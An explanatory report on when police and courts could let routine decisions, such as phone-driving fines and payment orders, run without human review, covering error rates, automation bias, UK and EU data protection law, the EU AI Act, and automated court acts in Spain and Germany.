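# When Could Police and Courts Let Routine Decisions Run Without Human Review?

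## Assisted and automated decisions: the basic terms

Automated decision-making in policing and justice is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people that police officers, prosecutors and judges would otherwise make unaided. Police forces use software to find traffic offences in photographs and to match faces against lists of wanted people. Courts use it to score defendants' risk of reoffending, to check paperwork and, in some places, to draft rulings. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a survey for a US policy organisation, found that these tools differ widely in technical sophistication, in purpose and in how far they influence human judgment.

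Usually a person approves the software's result before it takes effect. In some procedures, the law already lets the result take effect without that approval. Whether other routine decisions could run the same way depends on what the software does and what the person adds, so it helps to start by breaking down one simple decision.

### One fine, five stages

Fining a driver for holding a phone at the wheel takes five stages. A person or a machine has to detect the possible offence, filter out cases not worth pursuing, judge the evidence, impose the penalty and deal with any objection from the driver.

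Officers can detect offences entirely by themselves. DutchNews.nl (2025) described Dutch police driving around in a bus and looking into cars, shortly before new cameras began doing the same work 24 hours a day. The Dutch police also use a camera system called MONOcam. According to the government's Algorithm Register, its software finds a number plate in the image, then the windscreen above it, then the driver's side of that windscreen, where it searches for hands, electronic devices and phone holders. If it finds a hand holding a device that is not in a holder, it saves the photographs as a possible offence.

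Filtering gets less attention, although it settles most cases. Queensland's cameras photograph every passing vehicle. According to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, software deletes the images that show no possible offence and sends the rest to an authorised officer. For the great majority of drivers, therefore, no person reviews the image. Nobody complains, because these drivers aren't fined, but if the software misses an offence, no officer sees that image either. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI in public services, makes the general point that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are.

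The experiment in *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested one model on one task and did not observe real reviewers, but the logic applies to any camera system that filters before human review.

Most people who speak of human review mean the stage of judging the evidence. In South Australia, according to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a human adjudicator verifies the software's detection and a trained police officer then validates the video and images. A machine could do this stage too, since the software has already scored the image and an authority could decide to treat a high enough score as sufficient.

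Imposing the penalty takes little judgment because the law fixes the amount in advance. A computer can look up the registered owner, fill in the amount and print the notice. If the owner objects, South Australia lets them ask for a review, name another driver or choose prosecution, which brings the case before a court. People normally handle objections, though software could sort them or check the forms.

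*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of any system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The term "automated" therefore applies to individual functions, so an "automated fine" might mean that a machine detected the offence and an officer judged it, or that no person saw the case before the driver received the fine.

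### Assisted, automated, routine

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing a machine's output, with real power to decide otherwise. A solely automated decision is one made about a person without meaningful human involvement, even if someone formally signs it. DWF's *UK government publishes public sector guidance on automated decision making* explains that British government guidance from 2021 makes a similar distinction. UK and EU law have their own tests for distinguishing the two.

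Human involvement is meaningful if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a case that fell short of this. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Some researchers call it "quasi-automation" when a person formally decides but the system's recommendation shapes the result.

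A routine decision is made often and applies a fixed rule to checkable facts, with little or no discretion. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgement. The examples of judgement in OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) include whether to begin an investigation and whether a person has made reasonable efforts. Whether a driver held a phone is a much more objective question, although a blurred photograph can still require judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) observes that confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence.

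An adverse decision burdens the person it concerns, for example by fining or detaining them. A favourable decision benefits that person, as when a court releases a defendant or a prosecutor drops a case. A wrong favourable decision can harm someone else, such as a victim.

Finally, there are two broad kinds of software. A rule-based system follows rules that people wrote. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, gives the example of a program that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Developers build a learned system by showing it many examples and adjusting it until its outputs fit them. Phone detection normally needs a learned system because nobody can write rules for what every hand and phone looks like, but a simple rule-based program can set the fine.

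Simple programs fail too. In 2023 the Queensland government disclosed that its phone and seatbelt camera programme had wrongly given double demerit points to almost 2,000 motorists, which led to 626 incorrect licence suspensions. Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?* reports that the government blamed a human "input" error in the program's design. All of the drivers had committed the offence, so the mistake arose at the penalty stage, not in reading the photographs.

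### Three places for a person

In prior review, a person checks each case before the decision takes effect, as South Australia's two adjudicators do. Technical writing often calls this having a "human in the loop". *Human Agency and Oversight*, from a European Union expert group, defines the term as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.

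A person can instead supervise the system as a whole, which is called being "on the loop". This supervisor might never see an individual driver's photograph, but would track the number of fines per camera, investigate any sudden jump and switch off a faulty camera. Before launch, they could also use shadow running, in which the system decides real cases but its decisions have no effect, so that staff can compare them with human decisions.

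The last option is later review, in which a person looks at a case after the decision, either on request, as part of a random sample or because the law requires it. Review on request is the cheapest kind, but it helps only people who know about it and have the energy to ask. Mulach's article is about a Queensland driver who did not know he could email the revenue office for a review of his A$1,161 fine and expected to have to go to court.

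These arrangements can coexist, and a description such as "there is a human in the loop" is not enough to identify which of them an agency has. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, warns that many people who use the phrase never define which loop they mean.

### False positives, precision and thresholds

Suppose a camera photographs 1,000 drivers, of whom 25 are holding a phone. A 2021 study in South Australia found illegal phone use among the same share of observed drivers, 2.5%. The rest of the example is invented. The software gives every image a score from 0 to 100 and flags the driver if the score is above a threshold that the authority picks.

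| Threshold | Drivers flagged | Holding a phone | False positives | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 1 | 40% |
| 90 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 7 | 90% |

A false positive is a flagged driver who committed no offence. A missed case is an offender the system does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged drivers who did commit an offence, which is 24 out of 60 at the lower threshold. Raising the threshold removes nearly all the false positives, but six more offenders avoid a fine.

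"Accuracy" is much less useful, because a camera that flagged nobody would score higher than the system does at the lower threshold. It would classify 975 of the 1,000 drivers correctly, compared with the system's 963.

The right threshold depends on whether an officer checks each flag before a fine is issued. If an officer does, the 36 false positives may only take up the officer's time, but without that check they all become wrongful fines. Suppose the officer clears 30 of the 36 innocent drivers and confirms all 24 offenders. This results in six wrongful fines, compared with two under the stricter setting with no review, but six more offenders are also fined. Knowing that an arrangement includes a reviewer is therefore not enough to determine whether it produces fewer wrongful fines.

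An authority could combine a strict threshold with a human check, but the errors that pass a strict threshold tend to be convincing, which makes the check less effective. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), an experiment on face recognition, found that stricter settings reduced the number of algorithmic errors but made the remaining ones harder for people to detect. Untrained reviewers still caught about 80% of the false positives at the strictest setting.

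Precision also falls when offences become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 drivers held a phone, the same software at a threshold of 90 would flag three or four of them and about two innocent drivers, for a precision of roughly 64%. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a large database. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), an analysis of automation in policing, gives the example of a fingerprint system with a failure rate of 0.1%, which would produce around 1,000 false matches in a database of one million people and about 295,000 in one of 295 million.

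### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from earlier research that separates errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not detect it. The effect can be large. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures do not carry over directly to daily practice.

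In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and Horowitz (2026) gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and found them less prone to such distortions than a comparable public sample. Judges also often depart from a machine's advice. In an experiment cited in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, they followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. But overriding a machine doesn't prove good judgement, because the person may be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Working conditions also affect how much people rely on a machine, as the experiment in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* showed.

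The bias is hard to diagnose from a single mistake. In the Queensland case, the photographs showed the driver's phone in a windscreen mount, which the law allows. The software flagged him, the officer checked the photographs but did not stop the fine, and the revenue office withdrew it only after a journalist investigated. The officer may have deferred to the software or may have misread the photographs.

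### Why agencies might drop the check, and why others object

The first argument for relaxing prior review is the volume of decisions. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must verify over a dozen legal requirements. It found that 4% of 188 cases where the court had granted judgment had defects serious enough to rule it out. Human review at that speed still takes a lot of staff time and lets errors through. The paper proposes software that assists the reviewers and leaves the final decision with them.

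Supporters of automation also expect shorter delays and more consistent treatment. Two officers may read the same photograph differently, but a program with a fixed threshold gives the same result each time. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* lists uniform treatment of comparable cases and more staff time for complex ones among the possible benefits.

Consistency is harmful when the program is wrong. The same analysis contrasts the "retail bias" of individual caseworkers with the "wholesale bias" of a program. A caseworker with an odd prejudice who handles 12 cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year. If 300 such caseworkers use a program with the same bias, it can affect up to 900,000 people a year, and none of them can avoid it by going to a different office.

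Other objections, such as the loss of discretion, would remain even if the software made few errors. An officer at the roadside can hear an explanation and let a driver off with a warning, while a program applies the criteria it has. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has argued in its *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* that the law should not permit agencies to let automated systems make decisions that require discretion. Warren and colleagues argue that algorithms alone should never determine guilt, sentences or charges.

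Critics also worry that nobody will be answerable. Managers choose the system, programmers build it and staff work with its output, so each can blame the others when it goes wrong. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* calls this a "responsibility vacuum". To address this in Australia, OPC requires legislation that authorises automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible for them. A driver who is wrongly fined can then hold that official responsible, though the official may never have seen the photograph.

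## Police decisions without a person: the law in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British police may now let software alone make many decisions about people, including harmful ones, without a law that specifically allows it. Police in the European Union need such a law. Both rules come from data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people, and depend on whether a human took a real part in the decision.

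The British rules are sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Parliament added them through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and they have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They apply when police, prosecutors and similar bodies use personal data to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Parallel rules in the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, cover businesses and most other public bodies.

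Sections 50A to 50D don't give police any new powers. For example, a constable still needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to arrest someone without a warrant, and software can't take the constable's place. The sections matter most where the law already gives police a power without requiring a particular person to exercise it.

### The British test

Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so an officer's signature alone doesn't stop a decision from being solely automated. The Act doesn't define the phrase further, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their behaviour or reliability.

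The most detailed reading so far comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026) interprets the same words in the UK GDPR. ("ADM" is automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

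- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Human work on the system's design doesn't count either. On this reading, a decision can be AI-assisted only if someone reviews it beforehand, so if an officer looks at a fine only after the driver objects, the original fine was still solely automated.

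The draft also limits what counts as a decision. When a shop's system rejects a type of payment card that the business has chosen not to accept, the ICO says the person who set the rule made the decision. If this reading applied to police, the rules might not cover a program that only looks up the amount of a fine, but they would cover a machine-learning system that judges whether a driver is holding a phone. The boundary is unclear because the draft also lists issuing a fine among its examples of a legal effect.

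### Which decisions the rules cover

Sections 50B and 50C cover only "significant" decisions, meaning those with an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. A fine or a detention would normally qualify. Dropping a case doesn't qualify with respect to the suspect, because the effect on them is purely favourable. It might still be adverse for a victim whose data is in the file, but the Act does not settle that question. The UK GDPR definition also covers favourable legal effects.

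Section 50B sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone, as in face recognition. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, police may fully automate it only if a law requires or authorises the decision, or if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it. Police will rarely be able to rely on consent, because few suspects would agree and someone in custody may not feel free to refuse.

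### Four safeguards and an exemption

When police take a significant decision by software alone, section 50C requires them to have measures in place that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it.

These rights let a person seek review after a decision has been made. A driver who received an automated fine could explain that the object in the photograph was a wallet and ask an officer to look again, but the fine could already have taken effect.

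Police can withhold all four safeguards if this is necessary for a listed reason, such as protecting an investigation, public security or the rights of others. To use this exemption, they must also reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

Suppose software adds a suspected drug courier to a list of people to be searched at ports. Telling the courier could ruin the investigation, so an officer reconsiders the listing privately. This protects people who would never have known to ask for a review. However, the officer hears only the police's side, and the courier can't point out a mistake, such as the software confusing two people with the same name. The Act also sets no deadline in days, so the first search could come before the reconsideration.

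The ICO's summary for law enforcement agencies, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), presents the reconsideration under this provision as a new safeguard. The government's own summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, calls the provision an exemption from the safeguards. The exemption would be hard to justify for routine traffic fines, because the driver has to be told about the fine anyway.

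### What Parliament relaxed

The old rules, sections 49 and 50, started from a prohibition. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* summarises them for police, with a notice that the guidance is under review. The main changes are:

| | Old sections 49 and 50 | New sections 50A to 50D |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions using ordinary data | Prohibited unless a law required or authorised them | Allowed with safeguards |
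| Decisions using sensitive data | Same rule as for ordinary data | Prohibited without a law or explicit consent |
| Effects covered | Adverse legal effects and other significant effects | Adverse legal effects and similarly significant adverse effects |
| Time limits for review | One month to ask, one month for police to respond | None in the sections themselves |
| Withholding the safeguards | No exemption in these sections | Possible if a person reconsiders the decision |

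The "stricter" rule for sensitive data is therefore close to the old rule for all data, with consent added as an alternative. The new Act made the test of meaningful human involvement clearer by writing it into law, although a token review by police was already not enough under the old guidance.

Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, opposed the change, saying it weakened protection. The main objection is that a police force used to need a legal basis for any harmful decision it automated, but can now often go ahead and leave the affected person to ask for a review, which not everyone will do.

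The government argues that the new rules are simpler and help police tackle crime while keeping data protection standards high. In its summary, it stresses that people keep the safeguards and that police can set them aside only for limited reasons. This answers the claim that protection has disappeared, but not the objection that it now comes later. The change also matters less if a general policing power was already enough to "authorise" an automated decision under the old wording.

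Police have little experience that could settle the dispute, as solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes were rare in law enforcement, according to the ICO's older police guidance. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

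### What ministers and the regulator can still change

Section 50D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are similarly significant. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use this power to decide whether a review lasting a few seconds is enough. The minister can also add safeguards, such as a deadline for reviews.

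The ICO's summary for law enforcement agencies, updated on 19 June 2026, doesn't mention any regulations under section 50D. The government used a different power to make regulations on automated decisions, which took effect on 12 May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that these regulations require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The law firm expects the code to take effect in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

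The code will cover police. It must deal with processing under the 2018 Act, except by the intelligence services, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee. The minister described such codes as authoritative but non-binding, so a police force could depart from the code but might have to defend that choice in court.

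Until then, police have little up-to-date guidance. The draft with the five criteria went out for public consultation on 31 March 2026, but the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) makes clear that it does not cover law enforcement processing. The ICO planned to consult only selected stakeholders on the police version. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

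### The European rule: a law comes first

The EU's equivalent is Article 11 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision. That law must provide appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data also require suitable measures to protect the person. The Directive bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data.

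The old British sections put this Directive into UK law while the country was still in the EU. Both versions allow a parliament to approve automated decisions. The German or Dutch parliament, for example, could decide that certain fines need no prior review, as long as it provides the safeguards. In the EU a legislature must authorise such decisions first, while in the UK a police force can now usually start making them without asking Parliament, provided it doesn't use sensitive data.

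Article 11 covers police and other authorities, including courts, when they process data for criminal justice purposes. National rules on court procedure can add requirements, and Spain has a separate rule for automated court acts.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

An authority could try to avoid these rules by having software produce a score and leaving the last step to a person. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold lenders scores for how likely people were to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

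The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have rights against the lender but not against the agency, which was the only one able to explain the score.

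The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers private companies and many public bodies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under that article. The court's ruling was not about police, but Article 11 of the Directive uses similar wording, so the reasoning could well extend to a police risk score that officers almost always follow. British courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it.

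In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in 2022, the Court had already required human checks on systems that screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Staff must review each match by non-automated means, and the authorities may not use self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human involvement.

### The AI Act: oversight by design

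The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as how people use them. It treats some police uses as high-risk, including assessing a person's risk of offending, evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during investigations. Using AI to help a judge research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, is also high-risk.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

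The EU's human oversight requirement doesn't generally mean that someone must check every output, and a supervisor "on the loop" could be enough. The clearest exception is for systems that use biometric data to identify people from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for police if they consider it disproportionate.

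Complying with the AI Act does not authorise an automated decision, so police need to satisfy Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive separately. A program that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI, but its decisions can still fall under Article 11.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems on its high-risk list from the high-risk duties if they don't pose a significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicate applications. A court could probably use such a tool to sort its post without meeting those duties. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks defendants by risk can't qualify, even if ranking is only one small step in the procedure.

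The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for police and court uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. If the EU has adopted that delay, Article 14 doesn't yet bind these systems, so anyone relying on Article 14 should check the amended text. The original Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

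### Three officers

Three hypothetical officers show how these tests could apply. Anna approves 300 alerts an hour, Ben reviews only the cases a machine selects, and Clara can override the machine but never has.

Anna has 12 seconds per alert. That may be enough to see that a driver is holding a phone to his ear in a clear photograph. But if each alert is a risk score based on a dozen police records, she can't read the records in that time. In its draft, the ICO sets no minimum time, but it expects the reviewer to take the relevant data into account. Her approvals of the risk scores would therefore probably count as solely automated decisions. In the UK, her police force would then owe people the safeguards, which it may not have set up because it believed Anna was making the decisions. In the EU, the force would also need a law authorising such decisions.

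Ben's legal position depends on what happens to the cases he doesn't see. If the software discards them, as Queensland's cameras do with images that show no possible offence, nobody suffers an adverse effect and the British rules don't apply to them. If the software instead issues fines in the 9,000 clearest cases and sends Ben only the 1,000 doubtful ones, those 9,000 fines are solely automated decisions, however carefully he examines the rest. Choosing which cases to send him could also be a significant decision if it leads directly to something harmful, such as a search.

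Clara's case is the hardest to judge. She has the formal authority to change the result, and agreeing with a machine is reasonable if the machine is right. But the SCHUFA case shows that a court may consider how closely people follow a score in practice, as well as what they are allowed to do. British intelligence services have a much easier test to meet. Under the amended section 96 of the 2018 Act, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so neither Clara's decisions nor Anna's would count as entirely automated.

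A police force, like any organisation, could be wrong about whether its human reviewers are meaningfully involved in decisions. Inside Privacy reports that when the regulator studied automated recruitment tools, many employers described theirs as decision support, even though there was often no meaningful human involvement.

Clara's record means little unless we know the machine's error rate. Suppose she has approved 2,000 cases in a row. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, she was probably shown about 40 errors and approved them all. If it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, there is about an 82% chance that she was never shown an error. Her police force could find out which rate is closer by having a second officer decide a random sample of her cases without seeing the machine's answer.

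## Court acts issued by computer in Spain and Germany

Courts in Spain and Germany already issue some documents without a person approving each one. Spain allows this only for steps that need no legal interpretation. German courts use computers to order people to pay debts. They don't check whether the debts exist, because anyone who disputes a claim can send back a form and have a judge hear the case.

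Most of these are civil cases, so the GDPR applies instead of the rules for police. Article 22 of the GDPR, which was at issue in the SCHUFA case, lets a national law authorise solely automated decisions if that law provides suitable safeguards.

### Automated, proactive and assisted acts in Spain

Spain's rules are in Royal Decree-Law 6/2023, a government decree with the force of a statute. The official text, BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 6/2023, de 19 de diciembre* (2023), defines an automated act as one that a properly programmed information system produces without human intervention in the individual case. Article 56 covers procedural steps and "simple" resolutions, provided they need no legal interpretation. It gives six examples:

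- numbering the pages of a case file
- sending a case to the archive once the procedural conditions are met
- producing copies and certificates
- producing the court's record books
- checking that a representative has authority to act for a party
- declaring a decision final.

The list is open-ended, and most of it is clerical work. Declaring a decision final has bigger consequences. A judgment becomes final when the deadline for an appeal passes without one, so a program only has to compare the deadline with the record of incoming appeals. But if a clerk had recorded an appeal under the wrong case number, the program would still declare the judgment final.

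Article 56 has safeguards for such mistakes. Courts must be able to identify every automated act as automated, trace how the system produced it and justify it. Staff must also be able to do the same step by hand, and to disable, reverse or cancel acts the system has already produced.

A proactive act is an automated act that the system starts by itself, using information from one file to send a notice or produce an effect elsewhere. For example, a program could detect that a debtor has paid and close a related enforcement file.

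For assisted acts, under article 57, the system drafts all or part of a complex document. The draft can support a ruling, but it binds nobody until a judge, prosecutor or senior court official validates the final text and takes responsibility for it. The system may produce a draft only if the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it. The University of Oxford's *Spain* (2025), an overview of AI in criminal justice, interprets this provision as allowing the use of AI in preparing judicial decisions, including in criminal cases. Article 57 doesn't specify how carefully the judge must read the draft, so a judge who signs everything could be in the same position as Anna with her 300 alerts an hour.

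Article 58 applies to all three kinds. The criteria for decisions must be public and objective, and the system must keep a record of the decisions made. A national technical committee may write the specifications, supervise quality and, where appropriate, audit the system and its source code, but the article doesn't oblige anyone to carry out an audit.

### Does "automated" include AI?

Article 56 doesn't say whether a "properly programmed" system could be a learned system. Julià-Pijoan (2026) argues in *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* that it could not.

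His first argument is that article 56 mentions only programming, while article 57 mentions data and algorithms. He takes programming to mean giving a system explicit rules of the form "if X happens, do Y", which rules out learned systems. The definition in article 56 also largely repeats one from a 2007 law on electronic administration, which predates today's AI.

He also relies on the duty to trace and justify each act. If a rule-based program rejects a claim because an invoice is missing, a clerk can find the rule that caused the rejection. It is often much harder to work out why a deep learning system produced a particular result.

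The third argument concerns democratic legitimacy. Legislators decide how courts must proceed, so parties can know in advance what will happen in their case. A system that adjusted its own behaviour would set part of the procedure without legislators' approval.

This last argument is strongest against systems that keep learning while in use. A court could freeze a system after training, so that its settings changed only when someone updated them. But a frozen system can still be opaque, so the argument about traceability applies to it too.

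If Julià-Pijoan is right, the AI Act doesn't cover most of the systems that act alone. He points out that Spain's AI supervision agency is also limited to AI, and he suggests extending its functions to automated court procedures.

A single procedure can also combine the two technologies. Julià-Pijoan accepts that a rule-based program could work alongside AI that recognises documents. But if the AI misread the date on an invoice, the program would apply the correct rule to the wrong date. The ministry's project for automating debt claims won a prize from Spain's judiciary council in June 2026. El Derecho's *El CGPJ premia al Ministerio de Justicia por su impulso* (2026) describes the project as using both AI and automation.

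Spain's judiciary council (CGPJ) has separate rules for judges who use AI, set out in *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Julià-Pijoan cites them among several documents that say technology must not replace the judge.

### What Spain is automating

The main project concerns the *procedimiento monitorio*, the Spanish payment order procedure. A creditor files a money claim with supporting documents, and the court tells the debtor to pay or object within 20 days. If the debtor does neither, the creditor can ask for enforcement.

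Payment order claims make up as much as 60% of incoming civil cases, according to *Innovación en Justicia* (2025), a presentation by Spain's justice ministry. The ministry, which runs court technology in only some regions, counted 177,000 applications in 2022. By May 2025, courts in the judicial district of Murcia were registering these claims and allocating them to courts automatically.

To make this work, the ministry changed how creditors file. The Ministerio de Justicia's *Uso de formulario para proceso monitorio en LexNET* (2024) is a notice about a special form in LexNET, the system lawyers use to exchange documents with courts. A program can read the names and amounts from the form's fields instead of finding them in a letter. This removes one source of error, but what the creditor typed may still be false.

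The Ministerio de Justicia's *Datos para mejorar la confianza ciudadana en la justicia* (2025) sets out three planned phases. The first covers filing, registration and allocation, the second covers admission and the correction of defects, and the third covers the decision itself. The ministry has also announced AI assistants that would draft rulings on payment orders and airline claims for a judge to revise. The same debt claim could therefore involve an automated act when the court registers it and an assisted act when a judge decides it.

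Julià-Pijoan would automate more of the procedure. He argues that admitting a payment order claim means checking a closed list of conditions: that the debt is for money, that it is due and payable, and that the creditor has attached the required documents. If the claim passes, the program could demand payment immediately, which would merge filing, admission and the demand into one operation. He suggests the same for evictions for unpaid rent, and for divorces by mutual consent that involve no children and nobody whose legal capacity a court has modified.

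Issuing court acts by computer seems easiest to defend where a condition really is a yes-or-no question. A program can easily check that a landlord has attached a file labelled "lease", but someone, or something, has to read the file to check that it is a valid lease for this tenant and this flat.

Several other projects concern decisions outside ordinary lawsuits, or only the paperwork around them:

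- **Criminal records.** Software has processed more than a million files to propose cancelling the records of people who meet the legal conditions, so that they don't have to apply.
- **Court accounts.** Software handled over 2.8 million payments into and out of court accounts between April 2023 and March 2025, worth about €6.8 billion. They included child maintenance, compensation and fines.
- **Nationality.** Software has prepared more than 780,000 proposals to grant nationality to residents.
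- **Pardons and disability.** Julià-Pijoan lists the processing of pardons and the review of court measures for people with disabilities among the ministry's projects.

Cancelling a criminal record is a favourable decision, so a person whose record the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain. Someone it wrongly leaves out can still apply for cancellation. The pardon project can sensibly cover only the processing of requests, because deciding whether someone deserves a pardon requires discretion.

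### The safeguards Spain lacks

Julià-Pijoan supports automation but considers the current law inadequate. He wants the authorities to show, before a system starts, that each act is suitable for automation and that the code matches the law. A program that gave debtors 19 days instead of the legal 20 would be unlawful even if it ran without faults.

He would then open the design to a public hearing. Judges, prosecutors, lawyers, academics and civil liberties groups could look for problems before the program affected thousands of people. If the government went ahead, it would adopt a formal decision that people could challenge.

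The last part is a way to challenge individual results. He says courts should tell people that a computer produced the act, explain it in plain language and let them obtain human review. People could challenge the program as well as the outcome. With the 19-day deadline, a debtor could then argue that the code was wrong for everyone, which might expose the error much sooner than thousands of separate complaints.

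Julià-Pijoan would prioritise information that helps someone understand and contest the decision. Publishing everything wouldn't be enough, since a debtor can't do much with 10,000 lines of code. He warns that too much technical information can create an illusion of control.

The ministry publishes a weekly register of its AI tools, describing their data, algorithms and measures against bias. Julià-Pijoan notes that the documentation lawyers would need to bring a challenge is not public for every one of the ministry's rule-based robots. Spain may therefore be more open about some tools that only assist people than about programs that act alone.

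Twelve Spanish regions have powers over the administration of justice, and the ministry lists eight different case management systems. Julià-Pijoan argues that only the national government may turn procedural law into code, because doing so is a form of procedural legislation, which the constitution reserves for it. If regions programmed the same law differently, two people with identical claims could face different procedures.

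### The German payment order, step by step

Germany has allowed courts to process payment orders by machine since the late 1970s. The procedure, called the *Mahnverfahren*, is set out in sections 688 and following of the Code of Civil Procedure. Creditors file several million applications a year, and debtors object to only a minority of the orders.

Suppose a gym claims €480 in unpaid fees from Jonas, a former member.

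**1. The gym fills in the claim form** with both parties' details, the amount and the type of claim. It must also declare that it has already provided what the payment is for, or that the claim doesn't depend on its having done so. It doesn't attach the contract or any evidence.

**2. The payment order.** The computer checks that the application is complete and admissible, and court staff deal with applications that raise problems. If the application passes, the court issues the order without examining whether Jonas owes the money, and it has to tell him this in the order. The order carries the court's seal but needs no signature. Under the law, courts using machine processing should deal with applications by the next working day.

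**3. The first objection.** The court serves the order on Jonas with a form for objecting. He has two weeks to pay or object. He can dispute all or part of the claim without giving a reason. A later objection still counts if the court hasn't yet issued the enforcement order.

**4. The enforcement order.** If Jonas does nothing, the gym can apply for an enforcement order and must state whether he has paid anything in the meantime. The order has the same effect as a default judgment, so the gym can use it to send a bailiff or have part of Jonas's wages paid directly to the gym. If the gym doesn't apply within six months after the payment order is served, that order lapses.

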